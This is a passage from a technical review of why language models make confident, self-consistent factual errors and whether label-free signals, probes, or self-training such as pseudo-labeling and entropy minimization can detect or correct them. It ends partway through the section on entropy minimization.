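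There is less evidence on larger models, and most of it comes from tasks other than recalling facts. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) collected repeated runs by different people on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person on 28% of the questions, and for at least one person on 50%. Some of these errors depended on the order of the options, since accuracy fell when the options were shuffled, and a few questions seem to have had wrong or ambiguous answer keys. Errors that depend on option order are at least easy to expose without labels, by asking the question again with the options in a different order.

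Newer models repeat their errors too. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models that process images, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, had to follow a winding path and list its eight colours in order. When two runs of a model both failed on the same image, they gave exactly the same wrong list 42% to 74% of the time. Random errors would rarely match, because so many lists are possible.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

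Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they can demonstrably answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) named these errors CHOKE, for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". An error has to pass three checks to count as CHOKE.

1. The model knows the answer. It answers the plain question six times, once with its most probable tokens and five times at a temperature of 0.5, and all six answers match the reference.
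2. The model gets the question wrong when the prompt changes slightly, for example when a child asks for help with a school project before putting the question.
3. The model is certain of the wrong answer. Its confidence is above the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones in a balanced sample.

The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. Between 10% and 40% of the errors that passed the first two checks also passed the third.

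Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *HACK* with 56 prompts that resemble ordinary requests and found a range of 9% to 43%. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama-3.1-8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

These percentages are shares of a small group. In *HACK*, the models passed the six-answer test on about two thirds of TriviaQA questions and one third of Natural Questions. With the ordinary prompts, they answered 4% to 5% of these known questions wrongly on TriviaQA and 7% to 11% on Natural Questions. Multiplying all these figures together suggests that confident errors of this kind affect only about 0.2% to 1.5% of all questions. The models failed all six attempts on about 30% of TriviaQA and more than 60% of Natural Questions.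 Both studies exclude those questions, which may well account for most of the confident errors.

An answer can also count as "certain" without having a high probability. For the base version of Mistral-7B, the best threshold on first-token probability was only 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, though, about 20% of the errors on known questions had a probability of 0.9 or more.

The "knows" label has some independent support. Simhi and colleagues tested a technique called steering. They averaged the model's internal activations over right answers and over wrong ones, then added the difference to its activations as it answered. Steering supplies no facts, so it should mainly help when the model already has the right answer stored. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% where the model had failed all six attempts. The gap is consistent, but steering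 left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

Confident errors on known questions also tend to recur across prompts. In the earlier study, Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors Llama-3.1-8B made on TriviaQA under two prompts. The two sets overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

A model can repeat a confident error in every sample from one prompt and still answer correctly when the question is asked plainly. Comparing its answers across several wordings should therefore expose many of these errors without labels. The comparison wouldn't show which answer is right, but the model can abstain without that information.

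### Reasoning makes errors more alike, but rarer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They are hard to compare with models that don't, because the two groups usually also differ in training and size. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. The main comparison used the 8B and 32B versions on three mathematics benchmarks and two multiple-choice benchmarks, with eight samples per problem.

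Althoubi's measure, the collision index, is the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one problem are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose two of eight samples are right and the six wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. Then C = (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. If all six were 12, C would be 1, and if all six differed, it would be 0.

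The average index was higher with reasoning on in all ten pairings of model size and benchmark, with a median rise of 0.133. On GPQA, for example, the 8B model's index rose from 0.650 to 0.771. Many of the individual results are weak, and four of the ten confidence intervals include zero, so the main evidence is that the index rose in all ten pairings. These results are not fully independent, because they come from two related models.

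A reasoning model gets the easier problems right, so its remaining errors come from harder ones, where wrong answers might coincide more often anyway. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The index rose in nine of the ten pairings, and the tenth had too few such problems to use.

Reasoning also made the model wrong much less often. The share of problems with three or fewer right answers out of eight fell in all ten pairings, from 37% to 14% on average. Multiplying the number of problems with at least two errors by the average index shows the net effect on repeated errors. For the 8B model on GPQA, this gives 135 × 0.650 = 88 without reasoning and 100 × 0.771 = 77 with it. On MATH-500, it gives 44 without reasoning and 13 with it. So a larger share of the remaining errors repeat,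 but the model makes fewer repeated errors overall.

Althoubi then tested whether confidence could stop a repeated wrong answer from winning the vote. Seven methods gave more weight to the more confident of the eight samples. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations significantly beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56% of cases.

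This experiment tested choosing between answers, which is harder than abstaining. To correct a wrong majority, a signal has to favour a right answer that only a minority of samples gave, whereas a model only needs to recognise that the majority answer is doubtful to abstain. Agreement among samples was still good at identifying doubtful majorities on MATH-500, with an AUROC for the 8B model of 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it.

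The probability of the answer tokens was less dependable. When Althoubi combined six signals to predict whether the 8B model was right, answer probability had a positive weight with reasoning off and a negative weight with it on. This may be because the reasoning has already settled the answer, so the final tokens have a probability close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The change is a reason to be careful about applying Asaria and colleagues' log-probability recipe to reasoning models, although a negative weight in a combined score doesn't prove that answer probability alone would rank wrong answers above right ones.

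### How well confidence signals detect these errors

Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset to find out which signals detect self-consistent errors. One set paired right answers with self-consistent errors, and the other paired right answers with the same number of inconsistent errors. They tested three signals that need no labels, and a probe. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states (the numbers that pass between its layers) and learns from answers marked right or wrong. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, then the range across four models and two datasets.

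| Signal | Llama, self-consistent | Llama, inconsistent | All, self-consistent | All, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

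Semantic entropy is the best of the three label-free signals on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones. The samples for a self-consistent error all agree, so its entropy is zero and a right answer can at best tie with it. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it can't exceed 0.5 on these errors, and it is 0.45 if 90% of right answers are also unanimous. Two measured values are slightly above 0.5, probably because Tan and colleagues used 15 samples to select the errors and ten to compute entropy.

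P(True) does better because it prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true. A model may give the same wrong answer every time and still assign it a lower probability of being true than it assigns to right answers. On TriviaQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, without labels. A training recipe built on P(True) would therefore miss somewhat different errors from one built on semantic entropy.

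Detecting many confident errors still means losing many right answers. Huang and colleagues tried five ways of removing 324 confident errors by Llama-3-8B-Instruct without retraining it. When they required a method to keep at least 97% of the confident right answers, agreement among ten samples removed 6.8% of the errors and an entropy threshold removed 4.8%. The best method, which contrasts the predictions of different layers, removed 8.3%. Telling the model to admit uncertainty removed 5.6% of the errors but lost about a third of the right answers.

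Sampling still helps detect errors that only sound confident. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) studied an on-device Apple model whose confident errors looked like its right answers on the surface. Agreement among five samples still detected errors better than the best signal from a single answer, by 0.19 in AUROC on TriviaQA and 0.11 on a set of math problems. Many of those errors must therefore have varied from sample to sample, even though each one sounded confident.

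### Why no label-free signal can find them all

Better signals would help, but no internal signal can be guaranteed to separate errors from correct answers. In the earlier example of the time limit for an accident claim, suppose the limit is two years when a model's training ends, and the legislature later shortens it to one. The answer "two years" becomes wrong when the new law takes effect, but the model hasn't changed, so its samples, token probabilities and hidden states are the same as before. Any signal that flags the answer as an error after the change would also have flagged it before, when it was right.

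Suppose two worlds contain the same model and the same questions and differ only in which answer is true. A signal computed from the model alone has the same value in both, so any threshold that accepts the model's answer where it is true also accepts it where it is false. To guarantee that it catches every confident error, a method without labels would have to abstain on every answer that could be false in some such world, which includes almost every factual answer.

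Fine-tuning without labels doesn't solve this problem. It starts from the same model and the same unlabelled questions in both worlds, so it produces the same trained model, which answers or abstains identically whichever answer is true.

Althoubi works out a measurable version of the same limit for multiple-choice tests. Assume that a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. A lucky guess and an unlucky one look the same from inside the model, so no internal signal can rank one above the other. If the model's accuracy is a and the chance of guessing right is c, the share of questions it knows is K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the highest possible AUROC is

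K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of the four-option GPQA questions correctly. This gives a K of 0.18, which means that more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses and the highest possible AUROC is about 0.735. Agreement among its samples reached an AUROC of 0.605, which is low compared with a perfect score of 1 but less so compared with this maximum.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, within a mathematical model of the task, that a detector typically cannot learn to recognise false statements if it is trained only on true ones, but can if its training also includes false statements labelled as false.

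The two-worlds argument shows only that no internal signal is guaranteed to find confident errors. A world with different facts would usually have produced different training text, and so a different model. A false belief may rest on fewer documents than a true one, or on documents that contradict each other more, and the model's internal state may reflect this even when all its samples agree. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise says that internal signals can predict errors on average, but that certainty requires outside evidence. How much evidence of error a model's internal state contains is an empirical question.

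### What hidden states add

A model's internal state contains more information about its confidence than its outputs do. Kumaran and colleagues decoded language models' activations from just before the models answered, and found that token probabilities and stated confidence each captured only part of the confidence information there. But this extra information doesn't necessarily indicate whether an answer is true, since a model could represent a false belief in great detail.

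The probes in the table above test this more directly. On self-consistent errors, they scored 0.75 to 0.86 when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset, so hidden states carry evidence that the samples don't show. Some of that score may come from learning which topics in a dataset the model tends to get wrong. When they trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, the scores fell to 0.69 to 0.79. Adding a second model's hidden states raised the scores, but that uses information from outside the model, which a later section covers.

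A probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama on SciQ. A probe with that AUROC would be useful, but it would also reject some right answers. In the invented example, 420 of the 510 unanimous answers were right and 90 were wrong. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, a threshold that catches 45 of the errors would also reject about 81 right answers. The error rate would fall from 18% of the unanimous answers to 12% of those that remain.

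Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject of the question, and that a model can recall a strong but misleading association in much the same way as a fact. For example, a model that strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago may say that he was born there.

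Cheang and colleagues identified such errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and measuring how much the predicted answer changed. They classed an error as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors on 12,293 questions, which was 16% of all its errors. It made them on 14% of questions about the most popular subjects and 1% of questions about the least popular. People presumably ask about famous people and places often, so an average over mostly obscure subjects could understate how often users meet these errors.

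Probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 on Llama's unassociated errors but only 0.58 to 0.69 on associated ones, where token probability scored 0.49, no better than chance. These results are lower than Tan and colleagues', probably in part because Cheang and colleagues kept the errors that depend on the subject as strongly as right answers do. They therefore chose cases in which the internal processing was already similar to that for right answers.

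They also tested whether a model could learn from labels to abstain on these errors. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse 1,000 associated errors and keep 1,000 right answers, but it then refused only 33% of new associated errors. A second version, trained to refuse unassociated errors, refused 82% of new ones. It refused associated errors (28%) about as often as right answers (29.5%), so it had not learned to tell those two groups apart. Label-free training resembles the second version because it mostly teaches a model to abstain when it is unsure, so it is doubtful that the model would also learn to abstain on confident errors about well-known subjects.

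*HACK* gives a somewhat more favourable result for errors on known questions. Methods based on certainty or sampling detected errors well in general but did much worse on confident errors, while probes did only slightly worse on them. Simhi and colleagues improved the probes slightly by making confident errors 65% of the training examples, which required knowing first which confident answers were wrong.

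All of these probes learned from labels, which the label-free recipes are meant to avoid. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) trains a probe without them. The model reasons step by step about whether a statement is true, and its uncertainty about the verdict provides a pseudo-label for training the probe. This may catch some errors that sampling misses, as P(True) does, because the model judges a statement instead of producing one. But if the model confidently endorses a false statement, the pseudo-label marks it as true and the probe learns the error.

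## What happens when a classifier is trained on its own labels?

Methods that keep a model's own answers as training targets are a form of self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced. Researchers have used self-training since at least the 1990s, mostly on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels such as the ten digits. In some experiments the classifier became more confident in its mistakes, and in others it corrected many of them. Later theoretical work gives fairly precise conditions under which correction should happen, so we can ask whether factual questions meet them.

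### Pseudo-labels

Most of this history concerns semi-supervised learning, where people have labelled only a few of the examples. According to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024), most later methods for images improve on the one in Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013).

1. Each training step takes a batch of 32 labelled and 256 unlabelled images.
2. The network predicts a class for each unlabelled image. The most probable class becomes the pseudo-label, however low its probability is.
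3. One update of the weights makes both the true labels and the pseudo-labels more probable.
4. The network predicts again at the next step, so a pseudo-label can change at every update.

The loss is

L = (loss on true labels) + α(t) × (loss on pseudo-labels)

The weight α(t) is zero for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data), then rises linearly to 3 by epoch 600. The network's guesses are poor early in training, and a high weight would make it learn from them.

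Lee tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Pseudo-labels cut the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 labelled images, and from 3.7% to 2.8% with 3,000. Lee argues that they help because images of the same digit form dense clusters with few images in between, and pseudo-labels push the boundary between classes into those gaps. Pseudo-labels also made the network more certain, cutting the average entropy of its predictions on unlabelled images from 0.035 to 0.007. Lee therefore considers the method equivalent to entropy minimization, the subject of the next section.

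Label-free abstention training differs from Lee's method in two ways. It has no true labels to correct the model when a pseudo-label is wrong, but it usually computes its pseudo-labels once and keeps them, so a mistake made during training can't become a new target.

### Confirmation bias

A lower average error doesn't show what happened to the images that got a wrong pseudo-label. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied those images in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They use "confirmation bias" to mean a network fitting its own incorrect pseudo-labels, and describe a loop in which the network trains on wrong predictions, becomes more confident in them, and then resists change.

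Arazo and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small colour photographs for training, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. A 13-layer network first trained on the labelled images alone for ten epochs. It then trained on all the images, labelled and unlabelled, and at the end of each epoch its latest predictions replaced the old pseudo-labels. The researchers added two changes to this naive version, separately and together, and measured the error rate on 5,000 held-back images.

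| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| With at least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

With 500 labels, the naive version may have been worse than using no pseudo-labels. Networks trained only on the labelled images had an error rate of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Those two figures come from different test images and somewhat different training settings, so the comparison is loose, but the gaps are large and in opposite directions. Self-training seems to have hurt when the first pseudo-labels were bad and helped when they were decent.

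**Soft labels.** A hard pseudo-label gives all the probability to one class, while a soft one keeps the network's whole distribution, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. Arazo and colleagues found that soft labels worked better, though they give no figures. The reason is that the loss pushes a class's raw score by the target minus the current probability. If the network gives a wrong class 0.7, a hard label pushes its score up by 0.3, while a soft label copied from the same prediction doesn't push it at all. But soft labels can't be enough alone, because the naive version in the table already used them.

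**Mixup.** This technique trains the network on blends of two images and their labels:

x = δx₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ and y = δy₁ + (1 − δ)y₂

With δ = 0.7, a training image might be a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, with a target in the same proportions. The network therefore rarely trains on a fully certain target, and each wrong pseudo-label is repeatedly mixed with other examples, which probably makes it harder to memorise. With 4,000 labels, mixup accounted for nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10.

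With 500 labels among 50,000 images, a batch of 100 contains one labelled image on average. Arazo and colleagues repeated the labelled images so that every batch had at least 16. Adding this to mixup cut the error rate from 32.1% to 13.7% with 500 labels, but only from 7.2% to 6.9% with 4,000. With 500 labels, raising the minimum from 16 to 64 increased the error rate to 19.4%.

These changes also worked less well with a different architecture. A Wide ResNet trained with both of them and 500 labels still had an error rate of 29.5%, which Arazo and colleagues attributed to stronger confirmation bias. Randomly switching off a tenth of the units during training and varying the images' colours lowered it to 10.9%. With the same additions, the final version of the 13-layer network had an error rate of 8.8% on the test images, about a fifth of the rate from labels alone. Pseudo-labels that had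 looked harmful therefore became very useful once the training procedure limited how closely the network could fit them.

#### Did the wrong predictions become more certain?

Arazo and colleagues also tracked certainty on the images the network got wrong. Their measure, with M wrong predictions and C classes, is

r = −(1/M) Σ Σ (1/C) log p(class)

where the sums run over the wrong predictions and over the classes. With ten classes, r is 2.30 when the network spreads its probability evenly. It is 6.12 when the network gives one class 0.99 and divides the rest equally. They found that r rose sharply during naive training, and that mixup reduced it.

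This is fairly direct evidence that self-training can make a classifier more certain of its errors, but it has two weaknesses. The average covers whichever images are misclassified at that moment, so if training corrects the less certain errors first, r rises even if no individual error becomes more certain. The loss also contained a term that rewards certainty on every image, whether or not the classification is right, so some of the rise would probably have happened whatever the pseudo-labels were.

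A second term in the loss pushed the network to use all classes equally often. In a test with 500 labels and both changes in place, Arazo and colleagues weakened this balancing term and raised the weight of the certainty term from 0.1 to 2. The error rate rose from 22.9% to 84.0%, close to the 90% that guessing would give. The balancing term relies on knowing that the ten classes are equally common. It's hard to think of an equivalent for open factual questions, where nobody knows in advance how often "1912" should be the answer.

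#### Bad starts and uneven data

*Training from a Better Start Point* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2022) studies how confirmation bias depends on the number of labels, using a toy problem with two crescents of points and a stronger semi-supervised method called FlexMatch. Training with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class produced pseudo-labels of almost the same accuracy, but training with 2 produced much less accurate ones. Most of the damage happened early, and the network corrected few of its wrong pseudo-labels after the first 25 of 200 training iterations. Supplying better pseudo-labels from a separate clustering step helped most at the very start of training.

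A trained language model is in a better position than a network that has seen four labelled points, because it already answers many questions correctly. But this advantage depends on the question, since a model can be excellent on famous people and nearly always wrong about obscure ones.

Such unevenness also hurt image classifiers. In *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023) built three versions of MNIST. In one, half of the digits had only about a tenth of their usual images. In another, most images were ambiguous between two digits, and in the third, a few near-identical styles dominated each digit. Confirmation bias appeared in all three. When Gilhuber and colleagues added labels at random, the semi-supervised methods stopped improving early or did worse than training on the labels alone.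 Choosing which images to label gave much better results. Standard benchmarks may therefore make self-training look safer than it is, because their classes are equal in size and well separated.

### Semantic drift

Researchers working on text had already met a similar problem in the 1990s and 2000s, when they built word lists by bootstrapping, a method that starts from a handful of correct examples. To collect female first names, for instance, a program might begin with Mary, Patricia and Linda. It finds phrases where these names often appear, collects other words that appear in the same phrases, adds the best of them to the list and repeats the search with the longer list.

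The characteristic failure is semantic drift, which Curran and colleagues named in 2007. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, give the example of a list of first names that picks up Iris and Rose. Both are correct, but they also occur in phrases about gardens, and those phrases bring in other flowers, so the list shifts from first names to plants. Murphy and Curran (2007), in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, describe the wrong terms as infecting the category.

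McIntosh and Curran measured the decline on ten biomedical categories, such as diseases and drugs, using five starting words for each and having experts judge the results. In their better system, 90.3% of the first 200 words were correct. This fell to 82.3% for words 401 to 600 and 62.0% for words 801 to 1,000. Drift is probably not the only cause, because a program also runs out of easy words. But small differences in the starting words had large effects. Across random sets of correct starting words, their other system's precision over its first 100 words ranged from 58% to 79%.

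One remedy was to collect several categories at once and discard any word or phrase that fell into two of them in the same round. This assumes that each word has only one meaning, which Murphy and Curran admit is false, but it reduced drift considerably without anyone checking individual words. Extra categories, added only to catch words that tended to stray, raised average accuracy from 69% to 75% in one of their experiments.

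Semantic drift needs repeated rounds, because a wrong word does most of its harm by bringing in other wrong words. Abstention training that runs only once on frozen pseudo-labels avoids this, but the model can still fit the wrong answers it starts with, which is the other part of confirmation bias. If a developer repeated the procedure and used the trained model to generate the next set of targets, errors from one round could carry over into the next.

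### How self-training can correct errors

Self-training often produces a classifier more accurate than its pseudo-labels, even though a network that copied them perfectly would copy every mistake. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that self-training corrects wrong labels when the mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours and the network has to treat neighbours alike.

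Two examples are neighbours if small changes to each, such as slight shifts of an image, can make them meet. For a set V of examples in one class, let P(V) be its share of the class and N(V) the set of all its neighbours. The class expands by a factor c if

P(N(V)) ≥ min{c × P(V), 1}

for every set V up to a certain size. That size is ā, the share of wrong pseudo-labels in the class where they are most common. Wei and colleagues require ā to be below one third and the expansion factor to be above 3. In the error bound, c also can't exceed 1/ā.

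They then consider a student, meaning the network that learns from the pseudo-labels. Its training objective penalises it for disagreeing with them and for treating neighbours differently. The best possible student under this objective satisfies

student's error ≤ [2/(c − 1)] × pseudo-label error + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ

where μ is the share of examples that a small change can carry across a true class boundary.

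Suppose 10% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, c is 6 and μ is 0.1%. The first term is 2/5 of 10%, or 4%, and the second is 12/5 of 0.1%, or 0.24%. The student's error is therefore at most 4.24%, less than half the pseudo-labels' 10%.

An example shows why. Take a class of 1,000 examples, of which 100 have wrong pseudo-labels, and a student that always gives neighbours the same label. If the student corrects all 100, it disagrees with 100 pseudo-labels. Suppose it instead keeps the wrong label on 50 of them. With c = 6, those 50 have at least 300 neighbours (counting themselves), and the student must get all 300 wrong. At most 100 of these have wrong pseudo-labels, so the student contradicts at least 200 correct ones. Adding the 50 wrong labels it corrected gives at least 250 disagreements, so correcting every mistake fits the pseudo-labels better than keeping half of them.

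The break-even point is 20 mistakes, or 100/(c − 1). Below that, a small group of errors may survive because it has too few neighbours to create a large penalty. The student could also make up to 20 mistakes on examples whose labels were right, which explains the factor of 2 in the bound. When c is 3, the bound gives no improvement. If a quarter of the labels in some class are wrong, c can't exceed 4, so the bound can't guarantee that errors fall by more than a third.

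#### Evidence from images

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on images from an image generator, sorted into ten groups such as dogs and trucks. The first classifier reached 93.74% accuracy. A second, trained on the first's pseudo-labels with a penalty for inconsistency, reached 95.69%. They also searched for images that the first classifier got wrong and that lay close to other images in the same group. The second classifier got 67% of these right, and did better the closer the neighbour was, as the theory predicts.

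The measured expansion was modest, at a factor of about 3.2. The classifier got 6.3% of the images wrong, and the neighbourhood of those images made up at least 20% of the total. Even if every smaller set expanded by the same factor, the bound would only guarantee an error rate of at most about 5.7%, while the measured rate was 4.3%. The theorem's conditions are only sufficient, so correction can go further than the theorem guarantees and can happen when the conditions fail.

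A second experiment separated the effect of consistency from that of pseudo-labels. Wei and colleagues trained classifiers on one set of images and adapted them to a different set without labels. Pseudo-labels alone improved accuracy in all six pairings, by 2.5 to 7.9 percentage points. Adding the consistency penalty raised accuracy further in all six, but by very different amounts. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 79.8% when classifiers trained on plain digits were adapted to digits on coloured backgrounds, and from 62.0% to 62.3% for one pair of photograph collections. Wei and colleagues reported the best accuracy reached at any point in training. Identifying that point requires labels, so a user without them might get somewhat lower accuracy.

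*Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes a proof that self-training leads certain linear classifiers to the true boundary with fewer labelled examples if they start from a good enough point.

#### Evidence from text

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) extended the theory to text, with paraphrases as neighbours and a teacher that can decline to label some examples. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a film review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier whose input was a numerical summary of each review's meaning, produced by an existing language model.

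On negative reviews that contained the key words, the student corrected most of the teacher's errors, with an error rate of 4% against the teacher's 11%. On positive ones, the same student with the same training corrected none on balance, and was wrong 35% of the time against the teacher's 33%. The measured expansion was also much higher for negative reviews, at 0.85 against 0.50. (Lang and colleagues define expansion slightly differently, so these values aren't comparable with a c of 3.)

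Lang and colleagues also explain why the choice of student matters. A classifier that counts words could give weight only to "incredible" and "horrible". It would then match every pseudo-label and correct nothing. A student can correct the teacher's mistakes only if it can't fit them without making other errors.

Abstention training seems to fail this requirement because the student and the teacher are the same language model, and the targets are answers it already gives. The model can keep all its mistakes without making its other answers worse. This would explain why fine-tuning models only on their own answers changed their error rates so little in Asaria and colleagues' experiments.

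### Do facts have neighbours?

A developer could add the missing pressure by training the model to give the same answer to paraphrases of a question. We can only infer whether this would correct factual errors, because Wei and colleagues worked with images and Lang and colleagues with film reviews.

The theorem requires most examples in each class to have correct labels. A class of dog images contains thousands of similar pictures. For facts, the natural equivalent of a class is much smaller, roughly the different ways of asking one question. Suppose a class consists of 20 wordings of the question about Greenland's national animal, all neighbours of one another. If the model labels 18 of them "polar bear" and two "Arctic fox", ā is 10% and c is 10. The bound is 2/9 of 10%, or 2.2%. One wording is 5% of the class, so a single mistake would exceed the bound, and the student must get all 20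 right.

Suppose the model answers "two years" when asked the time limit for an accident claim, but the correct limit is one year. If it gives that answer to all 20 wordings of the question, every pseudo-label in the class is wrong, so ā is 100% and the theorem doesn't apply. A consistency penalty has nothing to change, because the model already gives these neighbours the same answer. If it answered "two years" to 18 wordings and "one year" to two, the penalty would tend to remove the two correct answers.

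Paraphrases should therefore help with errors on questions that a model normally answers correctly, like those that Simhi and colleagues produced by changing the prompt, but not with a false belief that the model holds under every wording. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these two kinds of error. A model that is right on 80% of the answers it keeps could be wrong on a fifth of the wordings of every question, which meets the condition, or on all the wordings of a fifth of the questions, which doesn't.

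Widening the neighbourhood to include other facts would help little, because one fact seldom determines another. Knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't help a model name the capital of Kazakhstan. A wider neighbourhood could also include questions that look similar but have different answers, such as those about the capitals of Australia and Austria. A model that had to give both the same answer would get at least one wrong. Such pairs raise μ in the theorem. If 10% of questions had a neighbour with a different answer and c were 6, the second term alone would allow an error rate of 24%.

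Some facts constrain each other. A person can't die before being born, and a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace may still answer "Obama" when asked which president was born in Hawaii. Such links could expose an error, but only if the model draws the inference, which a consistency penalty on paraphrases doesn't make it do. A common misconception may also come with related false beliefs that agree with it.

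Mathematics may be more favourable than factual recall because many problems share a method. Suppose a model multiplies two-digit numbers correctly almost every time, but its pseudo-labels include 17 × 24 = 398 (the correct answer is 408). A student model that has learned to multiply would need a special exception to keep 398. No general procedure produces the year of an obscure event, so a wrong year needs no such exception. The advantage disappears if the method is wrong. A model that always expands (a + b)² as a² + b² makes the same error in every related problem, so the labels on similar problems are consistent with the error.

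### The decision to abstain

Even if self-training can't supply the right answer, it might lead a model to abstain on a confident error. The decision to answer or abstain has only two labels, and questions with the same label have something in common, such as an obscure subject. This is presumably why models can apply what they learn in abstention training to new questions.

The condition of Wei and colleagues can also be applied to this decision. In the invented example of 1,000 questions, the model gets 380 wrong and should abstain on all of them. The confidence threshold gives 130 of these the wrong pseudo-label, "answer", which is 34% and just over the limit of one third. The stricter threshold, which keeps only unanimous answers, reduces this to 90, or 24%. But it also marks 200 of the 620 right answers for abstention, or 32%, so c can't exceed 3.1 and the bound guarantees at most a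 5% reduction in wrong decisions. A better signal would leave room for a larger guaranteed reduction, and correction could still happen without a guarantee.

The blind spot depends on which questions the confident errors resemble. A confident error about a little-known village resembles many uncertain questions, all with the target "I don't know", so the model may learn to abstain on it too. A confident error about a famous person mostly resembles questions the model answers correctly, so training favours answering it. Consistent with this, Cheang and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse other errors did not learn to refuse those that rest on a strong association with the subject.

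Abstention can spread too far in the same way. A right answer about an obscure subject also has many uncertain neighbours, and nothing in the training data shows that it should be treated differently. This may partly explain the excessive abstention that An and Xu found after semantic entropy fine-tuning.

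## Why does rewarding certainty help at first and then fail?

Training on pseudo-labels makes a classifier more certain as a by-product. Entropy minimization trains for certainty directly, by lowering the entropy of a model's predictions on unlabelled inputs, whether or not those predictions are correct. This often raises accuracy at first, both in image classifiers and in language models rewarded for giving consistent answers, but with enough training accuracy tends to fall again while certainty keeps rising.

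### The assumption behind entropy minimization

Unlabelled examples carry no information about the right labels unless one assumes some link between the inputs and the classes. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, assumed, as Lee later did, that the classes are well separated, with few examples near the boundary between them. They trained a classifier to maximise

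C = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) − λ Σ H(xⱼ)

The first sum runs over the labelled examples and rewards the right labels. The second runs over the unlabelled examples and is weighted by λ, with H(x) the entropy of the predicted classes. A classifier is least certain near its boundary, so training can lower the entropy by moving the boundary out of dense groups of examples. Grandvalet and Bengio show that one form of self-training is the special case λ = 1.

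With two classes, the entropy term pushes the prediction for each example towards the class that already has the higher probability. Let p be the probability of the first class and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. Lowering the entropy moves z in proportion to z × p(1 − p), which does not depend on the true class. At p = 0.5 there is no push. At 0.6 the push is 0.10 towards the first class, and at 0.4 it is 0.10 towards the second.

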